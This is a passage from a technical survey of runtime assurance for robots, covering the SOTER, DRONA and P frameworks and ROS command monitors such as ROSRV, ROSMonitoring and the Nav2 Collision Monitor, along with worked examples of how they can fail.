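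Early attempts to merge several barrier functions into one did not address whether the rules were compatible, according to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025). *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for a permitted command to exist. It also covers a milder failure, in which permitted commands exist but the filter stops the robot at the edge of the safe set and keeps it there. The robot is then safe but stuck, like the wall robot whose SC could only brake.

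When there are several robots, someone also has to decide which one gives way. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) treats feasibility and this allocation of responsibility together, for robots that may differ in how they move. The joint safe set contains the states in which all of the team's constraints hold. Responsibility can be allocated by a fixed rule such as "the other robot waits", but the delivery example shows that this can be a bad choice if the waiting robot is low on charge.

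Another approach is to check the task instead of the motion. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on runtime assurance for vehicles mostly concerns collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. Its framework checks whether a high-level command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, given the remaining checkpoints, restricted regions and remaining budget. A delivery robot with such a check could refuse a destination while it still had enough charge to go elsewhere.

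## Writing and compiling modules

Programmers can build an RTA module by hand from three ordinary ROS nodes, but they must keep many details consistent. The DM must subscribe to every topic that either controller reads, both controllers must publish on the same topics often enough, and only one controller's commands may reach the motors at a time. If a programmer gets one of these wrong, the safety proof no longer applies, but ROS still runs the program. In SOTER, the programmer declares these details, and the compiler can check them for consistency and generates the DM from them. The compiler has no model of the robot, so the programmer is still responsible for the conditions that depend on physics.

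### From declaration to decision module

A SOTER program consists of topics, nodes, functions and module declarations. In SOTER's syntax, the software for the robot in front of the wall could look like this, with periods in milliseconds:

```
topic wheelCommand : float;

node Drive period 50;
subscribes distance, speed;
publishes wheelCommand;
{ /* the advanced controller */ }

node BackOff period 50;
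subscribes distance, speed;
publishes wheelCommand;
{ /* brake, then reverse to a safe distance */ }

fun FarEnough (s : State) : bool { ... }
fun TooClose (s : State) : bool { ... }

rtamodule SafeDrive = { Drive, BackOff, 150, FarEnough, TooClose };
```

The body of a node can be any sequential program that reads the node's topics, computes a result and publishes it. In Desai and colleagues' drone software, the body of the AC calls the manufacturer's library.

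The last line has the same form as the patrol drone's SafeMotionPrimitive module declaration, with Δ in the middle and the tests for the safer set and imminent danger at the end. The compiler gives every module's DM the same switching rule, so a programmer can't forget to code the return to the AC or put the tests in the wrong order.

### What the compiler can check

The declaration contains neither φ_safe nor any description of how the robot moves, so the compiler can check only some of the five conditions for well-formedness.

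| Requirement | Who can establish it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1a, as declared | Compiler | Compares the three periods |
| P1b | Compiler | Compares the two lists of output topics |
| No shared nodes or outputs between modules | Compiler | Compares names across modules |
| P2a and P2b | Control engineer | Designs the SC with a tool such as FaSTrack |
| P3 and the danger test | Control engineer | Computes reachable sets with a tool such as the Level Set Toolbox |
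| P1a on the actual computer | Systems engineer | Analyses the timing of the operating system and runtime |

FaSTrack produces a controller that follows a planned path, together with a bound on how far the robot can stray from it. The Level Set Toolbox computes the states from which the robot could leave the safe set within 2Δ. It starts from the forbidden states and works backwards in small time steps, adding states from which some command leads into the set found so far.

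Someone then has to encode the results in the two Boolean functions, and the compiler can't check those functions against the computed sets. If `TooClose` always returned false, the program would still compile, but the DM would never take control away from the AC.

A more likely mistake is to change the decision period without updating the danger test. The test takes only the state as its argument, so the length of the look-ahead has to be written into the function. Suppose a programmer doubles the period from 150 to 300 milliseconds to save processor time but leaves `TooClose` unchanged. Both controllers still run often enough, so the module passes the compiler's checks. At 2 m/s, the DM now leaves the AC in control at 1.54 metres from the wall and doesn't check the state again for 0.3 seconds. If the SC then runs 50 milliseconds after the switch, the robot hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

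### The output table and the generated code

The compiler translates the program into C and stores its topics, nodes and functions in fixed arrays. A small runtime library runs each node at its declared period. The generated code can run on ROS or communicate with a drone over MAVLink, a common message protocol for autopilots.

The flags that the DMs set are entries in a shared table, one for each AC and SC. The patrol drone has three modules, so its table has six entries. When a node finishes its computation, the runtime looks up the node's entry before publishing the result. A DM changes both of its module's entries in a single step, so exactly one of the module's two controllers is enabled at any time.

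The table only blocks messages that a node publishes through SOTER. If the AC's third-party library sends commands directly to the motors, the DM cannot stop them. The table is a global variable in a C program, and C doesn't protect one part of a program's memory from another, so an AC that runs in the same process could enable itself by writing to a wrong address. SOTER's theorem assumes that this never happens. The virtual machines that Nesti and colleagues used would prevent it.

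The proof and the program also differ in how nodes read messages. Desai and colleagues simplify the formal model by giving each topic a single current value, which every new message replaces. In the language itself, each subscriber has a buffer, and the example node reads the next value from it. If the position arrives every 20 milliseconds and a DM takes one message from a plain queue every 150 milliseconds, then after ten seconds the DM has read 67 of the 500 messages and is using a position almost nine seconds old. For the theorem to apply, the DM must read the newest message and discard the rest.

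### P and the DRONA framework

SOTER's testing tool builds on P, a language that Desai, Gupta and colleagues (2013) designed for programs that react to events. They used P to write and check the core of the Windows 8 USB driver software.

A P program consists of state machines that run concurrently and send each other events. Each machine takes an event from its queue of incoming events and runs the handler that its current state defines for that event. The handler can change variables, send events, create new machines or move to another state. When a machine sends an event, it adds the event to the receiver's queue and continues without waiting. A P machine runs when it has an event to handle, unlike a SOTER node, which runs when its timer expires.

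*DRONA* (Desai, Saha and colleagues, 2017) applied P to teams of robots. Its main example is a fleet of drones that deliver mail in a city. The order of events matters when these drones plan their routes. Before planning a route, a drone's motion planner requests the current trajectory of every other drone and waits for all the replies. If two drones request each other's trajectories at the same moment, each could wait for the other forever. The planners therefore compare task numbers. The drone with the higher number replies with its present location, lets the other plan first and then waits for the new trajectory.

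Because the drones' clocks also disagree slightly, the planner avoids every place where another drone might be if it were a few steps ahead or behind. Even with this margin, computing a route took only about half a second on average with 128 robots on a 256 × 256 grid.

DRONA implements its planner and the rest of its generic software in fewer than 2,500 lines of P. It has no runtime assurance and lists runtime monitoring as future work. SOTER added runtime assurance a year later.

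### Testing the order of events

An ordinary test covers only the order of events the operating system happens to produce on that run. In systematic testing, an external scheduler decides which node or machine takes the next step. It tries one order after another, and when a run violates the specification, it outputs the exact sequence of steps so the programmer can replay the failure.

The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two nodes that each take ten steps, one at a time, can interleave in 184,756 ways. Most of these orders cannot occur on a real robot because both nodes run at set times. SOTER's scheduler therefore explores only "bounded-asynchronous" schedules, in which no node gets too far ahead of the others. If neither node may get more than one step ahead of the other, only 1,024 orders remain.

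In DRONA, if the clocks of two robots differ by at most β and each step takes τ, the robots' step counts differ by at most β/τ, rounded up. Desai and colleagues prove that every sequence of states the timed system can produce also appears in the simplified model that uses this bound. A test that assumed the robots move in perfect lockstep would miss real bugs, and one that allowed any order of steps would report failures that can't happen.

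The method found a serious bug in the mail drones. When events occurred in a rare order, a drone planned its route using another drone's old trajectory, and the two collided. Two hours of random simulation did not reproduce the bug, but the model checker Zing found it within seconds.

The team first used Zing to sample random executions of up to 1,000 steps, which found most of the bugs. They then had Zing enumerate every execution of up to 100 steps, with a limit of ten hours per configuration. Zing finished for two and four robots on grids of up to 32 × 32 cells, but with eight robots on the largest grid it reached only 78 steps.

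These limits affect DRONA's main theorem, which states that every route from the planner is collision-free. One step of the proof relies on model checking to show that a drone always plans with up-to-date trajectories. The reported runs cover at most eight robots and ten delivery requests. The team also ran the generated code with 128 simulated robots for 12 hours and found no bugs, but this was again random testing.

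### Replacing what nobody can analyse

A scheduler can control the steps of a P machine, but not what happens inside a neural network or a planning library. During testing, the programmer replaces such a component with an abstraction, a simple machine that makes arbitrary choices within stated limits. For example, an abstraction of the motion primitives could report arrival at the next waypoint after any number of steps, but always keep the robot inside a tube around the planned path.

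*Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, by Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, explains how P uses abstractions to split one large test into smaller ones. For a program with a client and a server, one test runs the real client with an abstract server, and another runs the real server with an abstract client. Two further tests check that the real client and server do only what their abstractions allow. Desai et al. report that this covers orders of magnitude more behaviour than testing the whole system at once.

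Nobody can run those last two checks on a black-box controller. A learned controller may leave the tube, and then the test results for the rest of the software no longer apply. The tube therefore becomes the safety specification of an RTA module, and the DM switches to the SC before the drone can leave the tube. *Combining model checking and runtime verification for safe robotics*, by Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, describes an earlier framework that monitored such assumptions during flight, using formulas about how signals change over time.

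Passing these tests does not prove that the physical robot will behave correctly. P's checker "cannot provide a proof of correctness", according to *What is P?*, a page by p-org, the project that maintains the language.

The user chooses how many schedules the checker explores, and the default is one. p-org's *Using P Compiler and Checker* recommends exploring 100,000 to find the easy bugs in a complex system, then billions on a cluster of computers to find the deep ones.

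Even a complete search would cover only the model. The model contains no wind, wheel slip or sensor noise unless the programmer adds them, and it moves the robot in discrete steps. A scheduler that keeps every node close to its declared period will also not explore long delays like those that caused SOTER's 34 simulated crashes.

### The port to ROS

The original SOTER generated its own periodic nodes. For the 2020 version, Shivakumar and colleagues rebuilt the framework around P machines and separated it from the software of any particular robot. Four kinds of machine pass the work down:

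- The task planner creates the robots and sends them destinations. Programmers write a new one for each application.
- The robot machine receives a robot's destinations in its queue and forwards them.
- The motion planner turns one destination at a time into a list of waypoints. It starts on the next destination when the plan executor reports that the robot has completed the last plan.
- The plan executor carries out the plan. Before each step, it asks a DM, which is also a P machine, whether to use the AC or the SC.

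The motion planner and the plan executor are both RTA modules. The P machines contain only the logic that decides which component acts when. The monitors, ACs and SCs are C++ functions in a separate library, which the P code calls as foreign functions. This library also connects the machines to ROS. A team can therefore replace a controller without changing the P code, or move to a different robot platform by rewriting the library.

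The team extended Catkin, the usual build system for ROS 1, to accept P files. The P compiler translates these files, and Catkin then compiles the result with the C++ library into a program that ROS can run.

This division limits what systematic testing can cover. The P checker explores the order of events and the choices of input data in a P program, but it doesn't analyse the arithmetic inside foreign C++ functions. Those functions contain the code that decides whether the robot is in danger, although Shivakumar and colleagues describe the software stack as formally verified.

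### Looking ahead by waypoints

The port also changed the DM's test from considering every possible command over the next 2Δ to checking whether any of the next Δ waypoints in the current plan is in a dangerous place. In the new test, Δ is a number of waypoints, not a length of time.

Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated drone on a 5 × 5 grid surrounded by walls. The motion planner has no information about the walls and sometimes picks points very close to them. When the DM finds such a point among the next Δ waypoints, the SC brings the drone back to the middle of the grid. With Δ = 2, the drone stayed further from the walls than with Δ = 1. The test is almost instantaneous because it only compares a few points with a map, and it can reject a bad plan long before the drone nears a wall.

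However, the test checks only the plan's waypoints, not what the AC does between them. Suppose the wall robot is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. Its next waypoint is 1 metre from the wall, and the one after that is off to the side. The programmer has marked everything within half a metre of the wall as dangerous, so both waypoints pass. If the AC accelerates at 2 m/s² all the way to the first waypoint, the robot arrives at about 3.2 m/s. It then needs 1.25 metres to stop but has only 1, so it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s even if the SC brakes immediately. Checking more waypoints would not help, because every waypoint is safe.

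Theorem 3.1 does not cover this DM, because the robot can still receive a dangerous command on the way to a safe waypoint. The port also calls the DM once per plan step, so the time between checks depends on the distance between waypoints and the robot's speed.

The remaining guarantee is that the robot is safe if the AC follows the plan closely enough and reaches each waypoint slowly enough for the SC to take over. The original SOTER was designed to avoid such assumptions about the AC. Engineers could restore much of the original guarantee by putting a verified tracking controller under the plan executor and widening every obstacle by that controller's maximum error.

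The battery test has a similar weakness. As Shivakumar and colleagues describe it, the delivery robots' DM checks that the charge is enough for the next Δ waypoints. If Δ = 2 and the charger is ten waypoints away, a robot could pass this test without having enough charge to reach the charger.

### What still has to be correct

SOTER removes the AC's code from the trusted base, apart from the limits on its commands and its access to memory. The rest of the trusted base is still long:

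- the model of the robot's motion, and the tools that compute reachable sets from it
- the SC and the two Boolean functions
- the state estimators and the map of obstacles
- the SOTER or P compiler, which comes without a proof of correctness, and the C or C++ compiler
- the runtime library and the operating system, including their timing
- the robot's hardware and its manufacturer's software, which the DRONA team also assumed to be correct

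In the ROS version, the list also includes the C++ library, the delivery of ROS messages and the AC's ability to follow its waypoints. The SC and the Boolean functions are the parts that change from robot to robot, so a team's own verification matters most there. An error in a compiler or an operating system is less likely in any one project, but it would affect every module.

### The public code and what followed

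The repository that Shivakumar and colleagues published for the ROS version had 25 commits, two contributors and no releases as of February 2026. It includes the two case studies and a virtual machine with everything installed for the drone example, although according to the instructions the simulation may be unstable in the virtual machine. Drona-Org, the group's project page, lists no paper on the framework after 2020.

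The code is now harder to run from scratch. The instructions use ROS 1's central name server and build with Catkin, but ROS 1 no longer receives support. They also don't specify which version of P to install. P's compile command has since changed, and its documented workflow now generates C#. The example in p-org's *P Foreign Interface* also uses C# foreign functions, whereas the port's controllers and monitors are all in C++.

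P itself is thriving, but mostly outside robotics. Desai had moved to Amazon by the time of the port, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) has developed P since 2019. p-org's *Case Studies* reports that engineers used P to check the design of strong consistency for Amazon's S3 storage service, a feature launched in December 2020. In another project, a P model of the update mechanism for small connected devices revealed three bugs that pointed to possible faults in the real software. The page still lists DRONA as the robotics example. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe this work as part of a longer effort at the company that began with another specification language, TLA+.

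Some newer tools address gaps described above. P, for example, now has a proof backend. The user supplies an invariant and, according to p-org, the tool checks whether every possible event preserves it and whether it implies the specification. This argument has the same form as the proof of Theorem 3.1 and has no depth limit, but it is still a proof about the model.

p-org's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* also lists PeasyAI, which uses AI to write P programs from design documents, and PObserve, which checks the logs of a running service against its P specification. PObserve reads logs after the event, so it is runtime verification and cannot override anything. None of the listed components generates a decision module. A team that wants SOTER's RTA modules on a current robot would have to update the old code or write the switching logic itself.

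## Intercepting and overriding commands in ROS

Most robots already run ROS software that nobody will rewrite as SOTER modules. Engineers can still add a monitor without changing the controller's code, because ROS nodes find each other by the names of their channels. A launch file (the file that starts the nodes) can rename the channel on which the controller publishes. The monitor then reads commands from the new channel and passes them on through the old one. This protects the robot only if every dangerous command passes through the monitor and the robot is safe when the monitor withholds a command.

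### Observing, filtering and taking over

Suppose the robot in front of the wall takes velocity commands, and its AC keeps it at 2 m/s for too long. A monitor that only subscribes to the robot's topics can publish a warning, but the robot still hits the wall. A monitor between the AC and the wheels can also drop the AC's next command. If the wheel controller holds the last command it received, the robot keeps moving at 2 m/s. If it brakes after half a second without a command, the robot travels a metre before braking and another half metre before it stops. If the monitor can send its own stop command, the robot needs only the half metre, plus the distance it covers during the usual delays.

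A monitor performs runtime verification if it only warns, and runtime assurance if it sends a stop command. A filter, which can only block messages, provides runtime assurance for some rules but not others. It can keep a gun from firing by blocking the trigger message, but a moving robot usually needs a command to stop, which a filter cannot send.

Most tools that connect ROS to a formal specification language only observe messages. They include the nodes that NASA's Ogma tool generates and the adapter that Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) describe in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*. The frameworks ROSRV and ROSMonitoring can also block messages or rewrite them according to a rule, so an engineer could turn an unsafe velocity command into a stop command. But a monitor that rewrites messages acts only when one arrives, so it cannot issue a stop command this way if the AC crashes and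 stops publishing.

SOTER can override commands, and so can a node that comes with Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, engineers define zones around the robot, and the node checks sensor data against them directly, without using the planner's map. If too many obstacle points fall inside a zone, the node scales down the velocity command or replaces it with a stop. It typically processes a laser scan in 4 to 5 milliseconds, but it has no hard real-time safety certification. A related node, the Collision Detector, uses the same zones but only reports what it detects.

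In SOTER's terms, the Collision Monitor is a DM with a very simple SC. Nothing checks that its zones are large enough. The example stop zone in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* reaches 0.4 metres ahead of the robot's reference point, but the wall robot needs 0.5 metres to stop from 2 m/s. The slow-down zone starts 0.2 metres earlier, a distance the robot covers in a tenth of a second at that speed. These sizes may suit a small, slow robot, but each team has to work out its own, as SOTER's users do with their danger tests.

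An SC that does more than brake needs a switch, and ROS has a standard component for that too. PAL Robotics' *twist_mux* describes a node that receives velocity commands on several topics and forwards those from one topic, based on priority, message age and locks. If the SC has a higher priority than the AC, it takes over as soon as it publishes. The AC regains control when the SC's last message times out, so the DM has to keep the SC publishing until the robot is in the safer set. If the DM crashes before it has started the SC, the AC stays in control.

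### ROSRV and the openness of ROS

Huang, Erdogan and colleagues built *ROSRV* (2014), an early framework for ROS 1, because any node could publish any message on any topic. A node could also shut down another node, or replace it by registering under the same name, so an attacker could swap the navigation node for a fake one that sends the robot the wrong way. *SROS* (2016) points out that the same openness made ROS pleasant for debugging and quick prototyping.

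The team's test robot was the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. It could shoot itself, and nothing in ROS or in the robot's own software prevented this.

ROSRV intercepts messages by exploiting how ROS 1 nodes find each other. A publisher registers its topic and address with a central node, the Master. The Master passes the address to subscribers, which connect to the publisher directly. ROSRV puts its own node, RVMaster, at the Master's usual port and moves the real Master to a hidden port behind a firewall. When a subscriber requests the publisher's address, RVMaster returns the address of a monitor. Messages then flow through the monitor without changes to either node's code. Shutdown commands and other requests to the Master also go through RVMaster, which can reject them.

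Under the rule for the paintball gun, whenever the robot reports the gun's angle, the monitor sets a variable to true if the angle is safe and to false if it isn't. The monitor drops any trigger message that arrives while the variable is false. The variable starts as false, so the gun can't fire before the first angle reading. However, its value never expires, so if the readings stop while the gun is at a safe angle, the monitor lets every later trigger through, wherever the gun is pointing.

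A separate policy file lists which machines may create a node with a given name, publish or subscribe on a topic, or send a command. On the LandShark, only the operator's computers could publish trigger messages. RVMaster identifies a machine by its IP address, because nodes report their own names. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop an attacker who runs a program on a trusted machine or forges an address, and they recommend separate virtual machines with encrypted links. All monitors run in one process, which added a few milliseconds per message with just over ten nodes but could become a bottleneck on a larger robot.

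By 2020, ROSRV's latest version worked only with ROS Groovy, which had been unsupported since 2014. ROS 2 has no Master to replace, so tools for it have to intercept messages somewhere else.

### ROSMonitoring and its separate oracle

*ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) moved the interception to the channel names. The user writes a configuration file that specifies the topics to intercept, their message types, the nodes involved, and whether the monitor should log or filter messages. A generator then edits the launch files and writes each monitor as a Python node.

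In the introductory example, a talker node publishes greetings on the topic `chatter`, and a listener node subscribes to it. The generator adds a line to the talker's launch file that renames its channel to `chatter_mon`, so the two nodes can no longer communicate directly. The monitor acts as a proxy, subscribing to `chatter_mon` and republishing the permitted messages on `chatter`. If the user leaves the nodes out of the configuration file, the generator renames nothing and the monitor only observes.

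The rules are kept outside the monitor, in a separate program called the oracle. The monitor converts each message to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to the oracle, which returns a verdict. An oracle can use any specification language as long as it can read the JSON messages. Ferrando and colleagues supply one oracle for RML, a language for describing permitted sequences of events, and another for temporal logics that can include time limits.

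The filtering test used a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. The rule set a lower maximum speed for turns than for driving straight, and the monitor dropped any command from the human operator that exceeded these limits. Dropping commands works here because each command also specifies how far to drive, so the rover stops at the end of the previous command if it receives no new one.

In a stress test, ten nodes published on ten topics. At 100 messages a second per node, the monitor delayed each message by less than a millisecond. At 500 a second, with one monitor for all ten topics, the run took almost four times as long and messages arrived up to several seconds late. During a five-second delay, the wall robot would travel 10 metres. Messages back up because the monitor sends events to the oracle one at a time to preserve their order. With ten monitors, one per topic, the overhead fell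 to about 9%. But a rule that relates two topics, such as the gun's angle and its trigger, can only be checked if one monitor receives the events from both.

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) added support for services and message ordering, and ported part of the framework to ROS 2. A service proxy checks both the request and the reply. To put messages from different topics in order, a monitor has to hold some back, which can block the robot's communication if an expected message never arrives.

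### The RTLola adapter on an unmanned aircraft

RTLola is a language for rules about streams of data that arrive at different times. Baumeister and colleagues' adapter turns an RTLola monitor into a ROS 2 node. The adapter lists the robot's topics, generates code that subscribes to them, and matches them by name to the rule's inputs. This saves a lot of work on a drone whose PX4 autopilot provides more than 50 topics. The adapter ignores message fields of unlimited length, so it can't read the distances in a standard ROS laser scan.

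The team flew the adapter on a hexacopter with a maximum take-off weight of 15.5 kilograms. Mannequins stood in for people near the landing site. A neural network searched the camera images for them about three times a second, and a conventional vision program looked for blobs in LiDAR depth images about 20 times a second. For each person the network detected, the drone's software called a service provided by the monitor, which returned "true" if a blob from the last 200 milliseconds lay inside the network's box around the person. The ground station showed confirmed detections in cyan and the others in pink.

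This was runtime verification, so the monitor returned verdicts but could not change the flight, and a human pilot stood by to take over. A landing system that relied on these verdicts would also need protection against undetected people, because the rule can remove detections but cannot add people whom the network missed. The monitor rejects a correct detection if the LiDAR misses the person or the blob sticks out of the box. The aircraft might then land on somebody, whereas a false alarm would only delay the landing.

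### Why dropping a message does not stop a task

Long tasks in ROS run as actions, which a filter for single messages handles badly. Suppose a client sends a robot to the other end of a building, and the action server (the node that carries out the task) accepts the goal. If a monitor then drops the progress reports, the robot keeps driving. Dropping the server's acceptance message doesn't stop it either, because the server has already started the task.

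*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents an extension of ROSMonitoring for ROS 2 actions. ROS 2 builds each action from three services and two topics. The services submit a goal, request its result and cancel it, while the topics carry feedback and status. The earlier version could intercept all five channels, but it treated them as unrelated. In the extension, the user declares the action once, and the generator creates a proxy for each channel. The monitor labels each event with the action, the step and the goal's unique identifier, and keeps a list of the goals in progress.

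Its response to a violation depends on how far the task has got:

| Event that breaks a rule | What the monitor does | What happens to the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client submits a goal | Returns a rejection without contacting the server | It never starts |
| Server accepts the goal | Sends the server a cancel request and returns a rejection to the client | It stops if the server agrees to cancel |
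| Server publishes feedback or status | Sends a cancel request and drops the message | It stops if the server agrees to cancel |
| Client requests the result | Returns "status unknown" | It continues |
| Server returns the result | Replaces the result with "aborted" | It has normally ended already |
| Client requests cancellation | Returns an error without contacting the server | It continues |
| Server replies to a cancel request | Repeats the cancel request and returns an error to the client | It stops if the server agrees to cancel |

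The safest time to intervene is before the server accepts a goal, since the robot has not moved yet. If the monitor blocks the request, it has to send the client a rejection, or the client will keep waiting for a reply. Once the server has accepted the goal, the monitor depends on the server to stop it.

By default, a ROS action server accepts every goal and rejects every cancellation, according to *Actions*, the reference page for the Python interface. Unless the programmer supplies a different cancellation function, nobody can stop the task through the action interface. In the case in the second row of the table, the client would then receive a rejection while the robot carried out the task. A client that acts on the rejection might send the robot a second goal.

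Stopping also takes time. The forum thread *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?* quotes the ROS 2 design document, which gives goals a separate "canceling" state so that the server can clean up before it ends the task. Software that relays the cancel request can add more delay. In *Asynchronous ROS2 Action Cancellation*, the developer amalnanavati (2024) reported that a relay between a web app and ROS 2 processed cancel requests only after the task had finished. A team that relies on cancellation therefore has to include the server's longest stopping time in its delay budget.

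### One monitor for the arm and the base

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the extension on a simulated mobile manipulator, a Husky wheeled base with a Kinova arm and gripper. Nav2 drives the base, and another package, MoveIt 2, plans the arm's movements. Nav2 doesn't check whether the arm is folded, and MoveIt 2 doesn't check whether the base is moving. The monitor enforced three rules that connect them:

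| Rule | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | G(nav_request ⇒ (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)) | A drive may start only if the arm is folded or in a compact carrying position. |
| P2 | G(arm_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active) | No arm movement may start during a drive. |
| P3 | G(gripper_open_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active) | The gripper may not start to open during a drive. |

G means "at every point of the run". The oracle computes the arm's position from the joint angles. It treats navigation as active from when Nav2 accepts a goal until Nav2 reports that this goal has ended, so it needs the goal's identifier.

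In the first scenario, the robot was on a five-metre drive with its arm folded when it received a request to unfold the arm. Without the monitor, the arm unfolded while the robot was driving. When the monitor was running, it rejected the request and the robot kept driving; it would allow a new request after the drive. In the second scenario, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open the gripper after two metres. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued to its destination. Neither scenario required changes to Nav2, MoveIt 2 or the robot's controllers.

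Here a filter counts as runtime assurance because the arm stays folded and the gripper stays closed when a request fails. The scenarios tested P2 and P3 with a forbidden request, but tested P1 only with permitted ones.

The three rules can also let the robot drive while its arm unfolds. Suppose the arm is folded, and a client requests an arm movement and, a tenth of a second later, a drive. P2 allows the arm movement because no drive is active. When the drive request arrives, the joints have hardly moved and may still count as folded, in which case P1 allows the drive too. A fourth rule that no drive may start during an arm movement would prevent this, and the monitor already intercepts the events needed to check it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando mention a related case as future work, in which a robot has grasped a fixed handle and should not drive off, even though it has no active arm task.

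### What the checks cost

To measure the overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used an action that computes Fibonacci numbers, with an oracle that approved everything. The server publishes the growing sequence as feedback after each new number. They tested 1 to 20 pairs of clients and servers, 1 to 20 goals per pair, and sequences of 2 to 20 numbers. They ran each of the 7,600 combinations five times with the monitor and five times without. The median slowdown was 6.52.

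That ratio is high because the tasks are short. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.877 seconds without the monitor and 8.766 seconds with it, or about 2 and 22 milliseconds per goal. An extra 20 milliseconds would add 0.2% to a drive that takes ten seconds.

With a single client and server, the monitor added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action, and the total grew in proportion to the number of actions. Across all conditions, the median added time per action rose from 5.45 milliseconds for sequences of two numbers to 16.80 for sequences of twenty. That is about 0.6 milliseconds for each extra number, which adds another feedback message and makes the later ones longer. At that rate, a ten-second drive with ten feedback messages a second would require about 60 milliseconds of checking, but most of it would happen while the robot was driving.

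For safety, the delay of one urgent event matters more than total run time. A few milliseconds would fit easily into the patrol drone's 300-millisecond budget, but the benchmark does not establish a maximum delay. It ran one goal at a time on a desktop computer, and a real oracle also needs time to evaluate its rules. A monitor's proxies share one connection to the oracle, and only one can use it at a time, so a burst of feedback from the arm could delay a check on the base. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to test concurrent goals, rewrite the monitor in C++ and build an oracle into it.

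### Commands that bypass the monitor

ROSMonitoring can rename either the publisher's or the subscriber's channel, and the choice affects how easily a command can bypass the monitor. Suppose a team renames the channel of the wall robot's AC, and somebody later connects a joystick node that publishes on `wheelCommand`. The wheels still subscribe to `wheelCommand`, so they receive the joystick's commands unchecked. If the team renames the wheels' channel instead, the AC and the joystick both publish on the channel the monitor listens to, so all their commands pass through it. A node could then bypass the monitor only by publishing on the new name, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

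The action extension renames the goal, result and cancel channels on the client's side, so a client not listed in the configuration file reaches the server directly. The proxies for an action also don't cover other channels that may accept the same command. For example, the standard trajectory controller in ros2_control accepts arm movements through an ordinary topic as well as an action.

Nav2 requires the Collision Monitor to be the last node before the wheels. To set this up, its tutorial has users remove a renaming from a launch file. If they forget, the node before the Collision Monitor publishes straight to the wheels, and the Collision Monitor receives no commands. The robot still drives normally, so the error shows only when the Collision Monitor should stop the robot and doesn't. The velocity interceptor in Safe-ROS, an architecture that separates safety functions from normal control,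 depends on the same kind of placement.

Renaming does not protect against a faulty or malicious node that publishes on the wheels' topic anyway. *Privadome* (2022), a study of delivery drones, notes that ROS 2 by itself does not authenticate senders and lets any application publish on any topic. Turning on ROS 2's security features remedies this. ROS's *Setting access controls* shows how a signed policy can limit a node to certain topics. For the wall robot, the policy should allow only the monitor to publish on the wheels' topic.

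Writing such a policy by hand for a whole robot takes a lot of work. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools that generate one from the nodes and topics of the running robot. Someone still has to review the generated policy, because if the joystick is already publishing to the wheels when the tool runs, the policy will allow it to continue. Several nodes can share one set of security credentials, which *SROS2* calls an enclave. If the AC and the monitor share an enclave, the AC may publish to any topic the monitor may.

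These policies cover only messages sent through ROS. Like SOTER's output table, they cannot stop a vendor library that writes to the motors directly, so the team also has to cut off the AC's access to the hardware.

### When the oracle fails

ROSMonitoring republishes a message only after the oracle approves it, so a crashed oracle blocks every message on a filtered topic. This is safe for the paintball gun, but the wall robot may keep going at its last speed, as it may when its commands are dropped.

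A frozen oracle is more dangerous with actions. The monitor waits for the oracle's verdict before it forwards each event, including the client's cancel requests. Unless the wait has a time limit, the robot keeps working on the goal it has accepted, and neither the monitor nor the client can cancel that goal through the proxies. Paltrinieri and Ferrando list cancellation and server failures among the cases they have yet to test.

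The planned built-in oracle would remove one possible point of failure, the connection between the two programs. A time limit on waiting for a verdict would help more. When it expires, the monitor should forward any cancel request without a verdict and cancel the active goals itself. In case the monitor freezes as well, the robot also needs a way to stop that does not use the proxies, such as a lease that expires at the motor controller.

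### Robots that cannot leave a rejected state

A monitor can enforce its rules correctly and still leave the robot stuck. If the mobile manipulator's arm jams halfway between its folded and unfolded positions, P1 rejects every drive command, including one to reach the charger. This is safe only if the robot can safely stay where it is, which may not be the case in a doorway or with a low battery. A filter has no SC that could drive the robot slowly to a safer place with the arm out.

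The Collision Monitor can cause the same problem because it keeps the robot stopped until the obstacle is gone, so a robot that stops for a wall stays stopped. In *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, a user named Michael found that the only way to get the robot moving again was to send it velocity commands directly, bypassing the monitor.

The reply to Michael recommends designing the zones carefully and making them depend on the robot's velocity. In Nav2's tutorial example, the zone for driving forward reaches 0.35 metres ahead, but the zone for reversing reaches only 0.2 metres ahead and 0.35 behind. If an obstacle is 0.3 metres in front, forward commands are therefore blocked, but the robot can still back away. This would let the wall robot retreat, as SOTER's condition P2b requires, provided that some controller commands it to reverse.

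According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, the Collision Monitor stops publishing zero-velocity commands after a timeout, one second by default, so that a system outside Nav2 can move the robot away from an obstacle. That system's commands do not pass through the Collision Monitor, so the outside system is effectively the robot's SC at that moment, and engineers have to verify it as one.

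## From a proved design to the code that runs

When engineers call a monitor or a fallback controller "verified", they may be making up to three separate claims:

- The design is safe, meaning that the switching rule keeps a mathematical model of the robot out of danger.
- The source code matches the design.
- The machine code matches the source code.

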